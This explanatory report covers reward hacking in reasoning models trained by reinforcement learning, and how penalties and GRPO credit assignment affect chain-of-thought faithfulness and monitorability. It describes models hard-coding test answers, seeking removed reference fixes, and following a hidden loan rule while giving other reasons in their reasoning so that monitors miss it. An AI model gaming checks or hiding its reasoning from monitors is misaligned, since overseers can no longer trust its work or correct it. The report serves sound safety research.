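# How Reward-Hacking Penalties Affect Reasoning Quality and Chain-of-Thought Monitorability

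## What are reward hacking and chain-of-thought monitoring?

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Chain-of-thought monitoring is one way to catch it. A second model reads the reasoning that the first model wrote before its answer and looks for signs of misbehaviour. Developers train models by rewarding their answers, but the rewards are never perfect, so models can hack them. The steps developers take against this hacking can also change the reasoning that the monitor reads.

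This report covers reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Developers train them to use this text to work through problems, for example by trying an approach, noticing that it fails and starting again.

### A coding task with three tests

Suppose developers ask such a model to write a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. The prompt lists 2020 and 2024 as examples of leap years and 2023 as an example of a year that is not. The model writes its reasoning and then its code, and this single attempt is called a rollout. In training, developers sample several rollouts for the same prompt, and a grader scores each one. Here the grader is a short program that runs the code on the three example years (programmers call such checks unit tests) and gives a reward of 1 if all three results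 are right and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model to make rollouts with above-average reward more likely, including both their reasoning and their code.

A reward of this kind is a verified-outcome reward, because it depends only on whether the final output passes a check. Training with such rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes the two common checks: comparing a response with a known solution, and running its code against tests. Neither needs a human judge, so developers can apply them to very large numbers of rollouts.

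Four rollouts on the leap-year task might turn out like this:

| What the code does | Passes the three tests? | Right for every year? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the full rule: divisible by 4, except century years not divisible by 400 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 | Yes | No, wrong for 1900 | 1 |
| Looks the year up in a list containing 2020 and 2024 | Yes | No, wrong for 2016 | 1 |
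| Has the condition the wrong way round | No | No | 0 |

The intended task is to write a function that works for every year. The reward is misspecified because it scores the second and third programs as if they did this. Both exploit the same loophole, the thin set of tests. The hack rate, which is the share of outputs that are reward hacks, is therefore two in four. If training then settles on the lookup list, the average reward rises from 0.75 to 1, while the share of correct programs falls from one in four to zero. Moya and colleagues show more generally that the expected reward depends on how many responses the grader accepts, regardless of how many of those are correct and how many are hacks, so a rising reward curve is no evidence that the hacks are going away.

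A task with only three tests is realistic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems that developers use for training, compared with 105.4 in an extended version. It also cites an audit of two other public benchmarks in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors don't average out like random noise, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. *SimHack* (2026) includes an environment designed to encourage the lookup list. Its prompt asks for minimalist code that passes the examples shown, and a rollout can earn full reward on those examples alone.

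Researchers differ on whether a reward hack has to be intentional. Moya and colleagues count any wrong answer that the grader accepts as a hack, so the divisible-by-4 program qualifies even if the model wrote it by mistake. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) also defines a hack by its result, as an output that the misspecified reward scores higher than the true reward would. Zhang distinguishes wrong code that reads as an honest attempt from code that contains a visible exploit.

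*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) looks instead at how a model tries to get its answer. Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux. Nearly every model searched for the fix that the project's programmers had later written, although Gui had removed it from the environment. Copying that fix would have produced good code, but it would still have been a hack because the intended task was to work out the fix.

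All of these cases fit the broad definition of reward hacking, which is earning reward through a loophole, but some are easier to catch by reading the chain of thought. A model that hard-codes answers or looks for someone else's fix may write down its plan, but a model that has simply forgotten about 1900 has no plan to reveal.

### Why developers want to read the reasoning

A monitor is a model that reads reasoning, outputs or both to detect misbehaviour. Unlike a grader's score, its verdict need not affect the reward. If the reasoning behind the lookup list contains a sentence like "the tests only use three years, so I can just list them", a monitor can flag the rollout without running any code.

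*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) makes the standard case for relying on chain-of-thought monitoring. This position paper, by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gives two reasons why reasoning text might reveal misbehaviour.

One reason is necessity. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token (a word or piece of a word). A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through the text written so far, so any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which works as the model's scratch memory. The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their thinking even when they don't need to. Researchers had already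 found traces with phrases as plain as "Let's hack". Training on outcomes also puts no direct reward on the reasoning, so the reasoning can include things that would lose reward if they appeared in the final output.

Necessity is the stronger reason, but it covers fewer cases than one would like. No current model needs to think out loud to write a leap-year function. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on a hard task, the visible reasoning may be harmless while the incriminating part stays in the model's internal activations. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives evidence that this is a practical concern. On some of its multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, two small models gave the hinted answer only if they reasoned first, and monitoring still fell short in such cases.

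The position paper calls the opportunity "fragile" because more training on outcomes could pull the text away from readable English, developers could start grading the reasoning itself, and new architectures could let models reason without writing. It recommends that developers measure monitorability and treat it as one factor when deciding what to train and release. Recent assessments are more pessimistic. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK AI Security Institute's testing of unreleased models that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

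### Three places to act against a hack

Developers who discover the lookup list can repair the task or the grader, for instance by adding 1900, 2000 and 2016 to the tests, so that the list no longer earns reward. They can instead penalise the output by running a detector on the code and taking reward away from flagged rollouts (a hack penalty), but the loophole stays open for any hack the detector misses. A milder variant is screening, where developers leave flagged rollouts out of the training update. Developers can also penalise the reasoning text, taking reward away when a monitor finds a plan to special-case the tests. This penalises the description of the hack, so the model can stop describing the hack and still use it.

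Repairing the grader is probably the best choice where it is possible, but a repaired grader can still make mistakes. Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the short MBPP tests and failed the extended ones, and could confirm only about 48% as wrong. A longer test suite is a better grader, but passing it is still not the same as doing the intended task.

An output penalty needs information from outside the training run. Moya and colleagues prove that hacks can't be distinguished from correct answers using only the full record of prompts, responses and pass-or-fail rewards. For example, three of the programs in the table above have the same reward, and only someone who knows the calendar can tell which of them deserve it.

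Penalising the reasoning is contested. Korbak and colleagues warn that directly supervising the chain of thought could make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, though they allow that some forms of supervision might improve behaviour enough to be worth the loss. They also point out that the same harm could arise less obviously if developers use a monitor to find and patch loopholes over many training runs, because the hacks that remain may be those that never appeared in the reasoning.

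### Reasoning quality, faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning quality, faithfulness and monitorability are different properties, and one can change without the others. People often fail to separate them when they say that reasoning has become "worse" or "less honest". Reasoning quality depends on whether the steps are correct and whether the answer uses them. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as hacking, from what it reads.

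*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a chain of thought that is monitorable but not faithful. A model doing long multiplication uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its chain of thought is then an incomplete record of the computation, but a monitor can still follow it by filling in that step.

Suppose a model working on the leap-year task reasons that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, and writes exactly that program. Its reasoning is faithful but wrong, and a monitor that checks the rule against 1900, which was not a leap year, will catch the mistake. Another model states the full rule correctly but then submits the lookup list. Its reasoning is unfaithful because the code doesn't use it, and a monitor that sees only the reasoning will probably clear the rollout. Yan and Hewitt found similar behavior in models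 trained on misspecified rewards.

Monitorability also depends on the reader. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts failures into three levels: the information is missing from the text, it is there but hard for anyone to understand, or it is stated plainly and the monitor still gets it wrong. Only the third is due to the monitor alone. An earlier paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), proposed easy-to-run measures of the text's coverage and legibility.

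Guan and colleagues at OpenAI say they care about faithfulness only insofar as it affects monitorability, because complete faithfulness is more than safety monitoring requires and may be impossible to measure. That seems right for catching hacks, but it isn't a good reason to ignore reasoning quality, because a model can be easy to monitor and still be bad at its job.

### Scoring a monitor

A monitor can miss hacks or flag honest rollouts, so measuring its accuracy takes two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hacks it flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest rollouts it doesn't flag.

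If a monitor flags 18 of 100 hacks and clears 95 of 100 honest rollouts, its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.18, its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.95, and their product is about 0.17. Researchers call this product g-mean squared because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. The 18% is the average share of hacks that the monitor caught in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, but the 95% is made up for this example.

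Multiplying the two rates gives a low score to a monitor that does well on only one of them. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. Flagging rollouts by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is higher than the score of the monitor in the example, even though the coin toss would flag 50 honest rollouts and the monitor flags only 5. A monitor can therefore score low because it flags few rollouts, even if its flags are fairly reliable, so both rates are worth checking before drawing conclusions.

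The TPR alone can be just as misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared monitors on models that received a nudge either openly or by implication. In one setting, the open nudge raised the TPR by 11 percentage points, but g-mean squared rose by only 0.01 because the monitor also wrongly flagged more cases where the nudge had no effect.

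Papers do not all compute the score in the same way. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the plain product. Yan and Hewitt report a version of that and also a more elaborate one, which compares a model trained on the misspecified reward with a control model trained on the true reward:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{TPR}}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_1 \cdot \text{TNR}_0}, \qquad R = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{h_1}$$

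Here $h_1$ is the hack rate of the model trained on the misspecified reward, and $h_0$ is the hack rate of the control. $\text{TNR}_1$ is the true negative rate on the first model's non-hacking rollouts, and $\text{TNR}_0$ is the true negative rate on all of the control's rollouts. The correction $R$ accounts for failures that can't be attributed to the misspecified reward, since even a properly trained model sometimes writes code that passes only the weak tests. If the first model hacks 60% of the time and the control 15%, then $R$ = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, and a monitor gets the maximum score on the first factor by flagging three-quarters of the hacks. With both true negative rates at 0.95, the monitor from the example scores 0.24 × 0.95 = 0.23 instead of 0.17, even though it catches the same hacks.

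The plain product doesn't account for how common hacks are, which matters a good deal in practice. If the same monitor reads 10,000 rollouts, of which 100 are hacks, it catches 18 hacks and raises 495 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 28 is real. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily try again. They add that much of the danger may come from models or people trying to evade the monitor, and a score from ordinary rollouts is a poor guide to how well it catches them.

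## How does a reward for the final answer change the reasoning before it?

On the leap-year task, the grader runs only the code, but each training update changes the probability of the whole rollout, most of which is usually reasoning.

### From a reward to an update

Call the prompt $q$, the reasoning $c$ and the output $o$. The model writes reasoning and output as a single string of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_L$, of which the first $K$ are reasoning. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far, so the probability of the whole rollout $z$ is a product:

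$$\pi_\theta(z \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid q, z_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $z_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Developers want weights that give a high expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid q)\, r(q, o)$$

The reward $r(q,o)$ doesn't contain $c$, because the grader checks only the output. It doesn't contain $\theta$ either, so changing the weights can raise $J$ only by shifting probability from low-reward rollouts to high-reward ones. The gradient of $J$ is the change in the weights that does this fastest. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns the sum over all possible rollouts into an average over rollouts that the model actually samples, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token:

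$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(q,o) \left( \sum_{t=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid q, z_{<t}) + \sum_{t=K+1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid q, z_{<t}) \right) \right]$$

Each term is the direction to move the weights to make one token more likely in its context. The first sum covers the reasoning and the second covers the output, and the same reward multiplies both. This is the policy gradient. Estimating it from sampled rollouts gives the 1992 algorithm REINFORCE.

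With rewards of 0 and 1, this raw form of REINFORCE raises the probability of every successful rollout and makes no update for failed ones, and its gradient estimates are very noisy. Developers therefore subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, such as the average reward on that prompt. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all rollouts always add up to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla \log \pi] = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$.

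### One advantage for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same prompt. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive it from REINFORCE step by step. For a group of $G$ rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, and the update is

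$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \hat{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_{i,t} \mid q, z_{i,<t})$$

The advantage has no index $t$, so every token in a rollout gets the same value. In the leap-year group, where the average reward is 0.75, every token of the three passing rollouts gets an advantage of +0.25, and every token of the failing one gets −0.75. The sentence that works out the century rule, the sentence that proposes a lookup list, and any filler before them all get +0.25.

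Mishra and colleagues prove that this holds for any reward that depends only on the output. GRPO compares rollouts with one another, but the comparison doesn't show which tokens within a rollout made the difference. When they trained a small Nemotron model on school maths problems, each update moved the weights in only about two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts. They suspect that training therefore reinforces whole reasoning templates and does little to break them into reusable steps.

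If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the formula makes all the advantages zero. So once it passes a task every time, the reward for that task no longer changes the model's reasoning, however odd that reasoning looks.

The standard version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the leap-year group, this would give advantages of about +0.58 and −1.73. Yan and Hewitt left this division out of their experiments. Most versions also limit how much one update can change a token's probability, and many add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself.

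The KL penalty affects some parts of the reasoning more than others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide a rollout into attempts at a solution and the short decisions between them, to stop or to try again. The advantage multiplies the gradients of both equally, but the penalty adds up token by token, so an attempt of several hundred tokens is penalized hundreds of times and the decision that follows it only once. They argue that training can therefore change when a model revises its work more easily than it can change how the model writes each attempt. In their arithmetic experiments, most of the improvement did come from better decisions.

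### What "back-propagating through reasoning tokens" means

GRPO treats the sampled text, including the reasoning, as fixed and computes how to change the model's weights to make that text more or less likely. It doesn't pass a correction from the grader back through the answer and the words of the reasoning. The grader is a program that returns a number with no derivative, and GRPO doesn't differentiate the random draw that selects each token from a set of separate options.

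The gradient still reaches the reasoning by two routes. The direct route is the first sum in the policy gradient, which multiplies each reasoning token's log-probability term by the advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely after this prompt, even if the answer did not use them.

The other route starts from the gradient terms for the answer tokens. The probability of an answer token depends on the reasoning through attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer uses vectors it computed at earlier positions. Back-propagation carries the gradient of the answer's log-probability through attention into the vectors at the reasoning positions and the weights that produced them, while the sampled words stay fixed. This changes what the model computes as it reads and writes those words, so that the answer can use those computations later.

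Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, examined this second route in ordinary language-model training, where the same dependence exists. They compared normal models with models trained with the gradient to earlier positions cut off. A normal model might learn to compute things at one position that are useful only for predicting words after the next one, which they call pre-caching. Or the computations that best predict the next word might also happen to help later, which they call breadcrumbs. They found clear pre-caching in a synthetic task. On natural text, breadcrumbs explained more than pre-caching did, although pre-caching increased with model size. How much pre-caching reinforcement learning adds is an open question.

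Leaving the reasoning tokens out of the update removes only the reward's direct effect on them. The terms for the answer tokens still change the computations that produce the reasoning. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so an update meant to change only the answer can change the wording of the next chain of thought.

### When credit follows cause, and when it doesn't

Every token in a rollout gets the same credit, and much of the error this causes cancels over many rollouts. Suppose three-quarters of the leap-year rollouts pass, and the sentence "Let me read the prompt again" is equally common among passes and failures. For every three times it gets +0.25, it gets −0.75 once, so its total credit is zero. A sentence that makes passing more likely appears in a larger share of passing rollouts than failing ones, so its total credit is positive.

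Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, make this exact. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and all the text so far, and let $p(s_t)$ be the probability that the model, continuing from there, ends with a rewarded answer. Averaged over many rollouts, the policy gradient credits each token with the change it makes to that probability:

$$A(s_t, z_t) = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$$

The same holds for GRPO with large groups, up to a factor that depends only on the model's success rate on the prompt, and no one has to grade the reasoning steps.

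Pang and Wang's result shows that, for a fixed context and with enough samples, the average credit a token receives measures how much writing that token changes the chance of reward, because the model picks its next token at random given the text so far, much as a trial assigns patients to a drug at random. The common claim that reinforcement learning reinforces whatever correlates with reward therefore needs qualifying.

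But real training is messier. Yan and Hewitt used groups of eight, and in a group that small a useless sentence can easily be reinforced because it appeared by chance in the rewarded rollouts. A sentence can also raise the reward without giving a reason for the answer, by making the model more likely to choose the one that happens to be rewarded. And a sentence that helped early in training may make no difference once the model can produce the answer without it. Its average credit is then zero, so training neither reinforces nor removes it.

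The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) builds a theory on this last possibility. Its author had expected training to make every token of a chain of thought useful, but came to think that much of the text is a leftover that training never removed, like a vestigial organ. The author advises asking why traces like a given one were associated with high reward during training before asking how that trace helps the model. The main evidence comes from an experiment with loan applications.

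### The loan experiment

In *Do Models Say What They Learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, to approve or reject loans. Each application listed the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The rewarded answer followed a hidden rule: approve Canadians and reject Americans. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

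After about 150 training steps, the model's recommendations agreed with the rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Its reasoning never gave nationality as a reason for the decision. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly in a recap of the applicant's details.

The model changed its other reasons to fit its decision. Arditi and colleagues gave it two applications from a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded income by about $1,090. The applications were identical except for nationality. The model wrote that the deficit was too small to be a major concern when the applicant was Canadian, but that it made the risk of default relatively high when the applicant was American.

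*Vestigial reasoning in RL* predicted that the trained model would do nearly as well with no reasoning at all. Arditi tested this by forcing the model to begin its response with the recommendation. The model agreed with the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions, which still asked for reasoning, and 81.3% of the time under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the model could apply most of the rule without writing any reasoning first. The post attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format, which is plausible but untested.

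In an earlier test, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, and let the model answer again from the same reasoning. If the recommendations came straight from the prompt, they should have flipped, but about 85% stayed the same. That fell to 75% when the model could add to the reasoning before answering, and to about 37% when it had to rewrite the second half of the reasoning.

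The two tests are consistent if the model has two ways to reach its answer. It can use the nationality in the prompt when there is no reasoning to read. When there is reasoning, it mostly follows that, and the reasoning's slant already reflects the nationality. The reasoning is then redundant for much of the task, but it still influences the answer, so "vestigial" is too strong a word for it. A commenter on the original post expected this dependence on the reasoning to fade with longer training, since reading one word in the prompt is more reliable than reading a long rationalization.

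This result complicates monitoring because the reasoning influences the answer without containing the rule. A test that edits the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes would still find that the reasoning matters.

### Why some factors come to be mentioned and others don't

Arditi and colleagues repeated the training with other hidden rules, based on factors such as education, occupation or whether income exceeded expenses. Before training on each rule, they measured the correlation between the model openly using the factor in its reasoning and giving the rewarded answer. Training tended to make the model cite the factor more often when this correlation was positive and less often when it was negative.

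*Vestigial reasoning in RL* uses two of the rules to explain how this could work. Under the rule "approve if income exceeds expenses", an untrained model that mentions the applicant's finances usually argues for the rewarded answer, so training reinforces talk of finances. Under the reverse rule, the same argument leads to the wrong answer, so the rewarded rollouts more often play down the finances or dwell on the applicant's master's degree. Training reinforces that talk, and the model ends up following a rule about finances while writing about something else. Nationality is an extreme case because the untrained model never argued from it openly, and training can only reinforce text that the model sometimes writes.

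The reasoning changed much less than the recommendations, which the hidden rule came to determine almost completely. Arditi and colleagues call these results preliminary. Another model judged whether each response used a factor, but it had trouble when the reasoning called the applicant's finances important and then drew inconsistent conclusions from them.

The full theory in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* is a hypothesis that goes further than the data. Early in training, open reasoning about the right factor raises the chance of reward, so it becomes more common. Meanwhile, the model is learning to get the answer in one internal step. Once it can, open and silent reasoning earn the same reward, and whatever mixture of the two exists when training converges stays in place. This matches the algebra, in which a group with equal rewards produces no update. But no one has followed the reasoning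 through training to check whether this happens, and the author warns that parts of the post may be significantly wrong.

The best objection in the comments was a guess that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if developers penalised long chains of thought, otherwise rewarded only the outcome, and tested the model on inputs like those it had trained on. Some of the wordiest models, including DeepSeek-R1, had no length penalty in training. The author agreed that a penalty would probably work, but pointed out that it is also a form of supervision on the reasoning and might push models to pack meaning into fewer, less readable words. On the loan task, a penalty would probably remove the reasoning entirely, and the author would rather have leftover reasoning to read than none.

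Later evidence on length penalties is more encouraging than this exchange might suggest. In *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL* (2026), Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B and a second small model on maths problems, rewarding correct answers more when they were shorter. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, the share whose reasoning openly relied on the hint rose as the chains of thought got shorter. In the most heavily penalised model, about 59% of this gain remained after they accounted for length alone, and they could not explain the remainder.

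The penalty also lowered accuracy at counting the spelling mistakes in a long text, from 94% for the original model to 84% for the penalised one, partly because the penalised model had begun to check whole paragraphs at once. The experiment doesn't settle whether the commenter's guess is right, because it measured whether models acknowledge using a hint, not whether they need the rest of what they write.

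### A task that can't be done without reasoning

A model can apply the loan rule in a single step, so it can follow the rule even if its reasoning has little to do with it. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse a task that a model cannot solve in a single step.

The prompt lists the links of two separate chains, each with $n$ points, in jumbled order, then names a starting point on one chain. The model has to give the last point of that chain. It can write any number of other points first, and the rollout stops when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 for the correct last point and 0 for the other, so guessing between them succeeds half the time.

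Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, and with limits on numerical precision, no Transformer of fixed depth can solve every version of this task in one step. A one-layer Transformer can solve it by writing out the points one after another. But the reward doesn't single out that method. A model that mostly walks backwards and only now and then forwards, wandering for as long as one likes before it reaches the end, can also score close to 1. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training on the final answer nevertheless leads to the direct walk, under these conditions:

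- A fixed share of the training prompts must be easy, with a starting point only a few links from the end. The proof also needs the remaining prompts to be hard ones, a requirement that the authors think they could remove.
- Before training, the model must already step forwards somewhat more often than backwards, and must have some chance of hopping to the other chain.
- The model is a single-layer Transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. Training adjusts only its attention weights, from a symmetric starting point, and follows the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from samples.

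If $c$ is the share of easy prompts, then after a training time of order $n^2 / (c\,\varepsilon^2)$ each step goes forward with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ from any starting point, including those absent from training. If every prompt starts farther from the end than some fixed fraction of the chain's length, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

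The difference comes from how much each step changes $p$. An untrained model often makes a long jump, which moves it at least two places nearer to or further from an end. After a long jump, the symmetry of the set-up makes both ends equally likely, so the earlier steps no longer matter. A model that starts far from the end will almost certainly make a long jump before it arrives, so one forward step at the beginning barely changes the chance of reward, and the gradient is close to zero. When the model starts two links from the end, a forward step changes that chance noticeably. The model learns to step forwards there, and because the same weights govern every step, it also does so on long walks.

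Most of the simplifications probably don't matter much, because small experiments without them showed the same behaviour. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on systems of arithmetic equations, again with a reward only for the final answer and its format. After training only on problems of the highest complexity, level 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on levels 1 to 10. Training only on very simple problems also failed. On a version of the task with a single chain of equations, 98 of 100 correct solutions used the sensible method of tracing the chain backwards and then computing the values forwards.

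Outcome training may remove text that endangers the answer and leave harmless text alone. That would explain why training favours efficient reasoning here without any length penalty, which seems to contradict the vestigial theory. In the chain task, every unnecessary step is another chance to jump to the wrong chain, so extra steps tend to lower the reward, whereas a remark about an applicant's degree does not.

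Pang and Wang's experiments support the same conclusion. They trained a model to find inputs that a given function turns into a given string of digits. The model could work backwards through the function or try out candidates by brute force. When they cut the token limit for each rollout from about 8,000 to 5,000, which makes brute force riskier, the model worked backwards more often on unfamiliar problems. Mixing in problems with only one solution had a similar effect. The reward was for correct solutions throughout, so the reasoning that training produced depended heavily on the tasks and the token limit. These results don't show whether such reasoning is also better by other measures, which researchers have tested directly.

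### Giving tokens different credit

Developers can also change how credit is divided among tokens. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) keep GRPO's advantage for the rollout but give more of it to tokens with more influence on the answer (*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*).

Their more accurate version measures influence by deletion. It replaces one reasoning token with a blank, runs the model again and records how far the probabilities of the possible answers move. If $P$ is the original distribution over answers and $P^{(t)}$ the distribution with token $t$ blanked out, the importance of the token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

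$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P \,\|\, P^{(t)}\right)$$

This takes an extra run of the model for every token. A version that needs less compute adds a little random noise to the model's internal representation of all the tokens at once, then uses a single backward pass to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token.

The method then rescales the scores within each rollout to lie between 0 and 1 and turns them into weights. With the paper's settings, the weight rises from 0 for the least important token to 1 at a score of 0.4, and then to 3 for the most important token. Finally, the method rescales the weights to average 1, which keeps the rollout's total credit the same. For a rollout of four tokens with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, the weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 3 before this last step and about 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67 after it. If the rollout's advantage is +0.25, the first token now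 gets no credit and the last gets about +0.67.

This weighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on a set of maths benchmarks from 51.3 with plain GRPO to 53.7, and the version that needs less compute raised it to 53.2. Random weights gave 51.1, so the gain depends on which tokens get the credit. The gain is modest, and researchers disagree about the principle behind it. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) also measures how sensitive the outcome is to each token, but gives the more sensitive tokens smaller weights.

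Neither method would remove leftover reasoning. In Li and colleagues' scheme, a token with no influence gets a weight near zero in both failed and successful rollouts, so training stops reinforcing it but doesn't discourage it. Their scores also measure influence on the answer, whether or not the answer deserves its reward. On the leap-year task, the sentence that proposes the lookup list would probably score high, so the method would reinforce it more strongly than plain GRPO does.

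## Does rewarding correct answers produce better reasoning?

The leap-year tests rewarded the lookup list because they covered too few cases. When the check is sound, as with a maths problem that has a correct answer key, every rewarded answer is right. But the grader still doesn't check the reasoning, which may or may not improve along with the answers. Researchers have reached conclusions that seem to conflict, partly because some measured reasoning quality and others measured faithfulness or monitorability.

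### Is the reasoning used, and is it enough?

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two scores for a reasoning trace. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace alone leads another model to the answer.

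To compute CIR, they cut the trace after its first $k$ tokens and force the model to answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it then gives the same answer as it gave after the full trace, and $p_T$ the probability of that answer with all $T$ tokens in place. CIR is the average distance between the two over every possible cut:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

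Bernoulli($p$) is a coin toss that comes up heads with probability $p$, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. If a trace has four tokens and the probability of the final answer after each one is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, so CIR is 0.30. If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.9, CIR would be about 0.003, because the model had nearly settled on its answer from the start.

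To compute SR, they delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace $c$, which leaves $c'$. A verifier model (GPT-4o mini) then follows $c'$ to an answer twice, once with the question $q$ in view and once without it:

$$\text{SR}(q,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}(q,c') = \hat{y}(c') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the verifier's answer. For the question 17 × 24, the trace "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so add them" scores 1 because the verifier can reach 408 without seeing the question. The trace "Multiply the two numbers, then check the result" scores 0 because the verifier needs the question to know which numbers to multiply.

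Neither score depends on whether the steps are correct. A model that works out the answer in the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest checking it will get a low CIR score, even if it needed that first tenth.

### Results on 40 kinds of puzzle

Yu and colleagues trained one Llama model and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models could already follow instructions but had not been trained to reason before answering. The 40 tasks, which included geometry, ciphers, small sudokus and matrix operations, came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of problem that a program can score. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, rewarding only the answer and limiting reasoning to 1,024 tokens.

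The most detailed results are for the 3-billion-parameter model, where CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer on those tasks was more or less fixed before it reasoned. Tasks that started with high scores tended to keep them (rank correlation between initial and final values: 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR).

On the geometry task, training produced traces with actual slopes, line equations and a computed intersection. On a task that applies a list of operations to a matrix, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to a plan with no intermediate matrices. In the most extreme case, the Llama model's whole trace on a number puzzle called futoshiki was, by the end of training, "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

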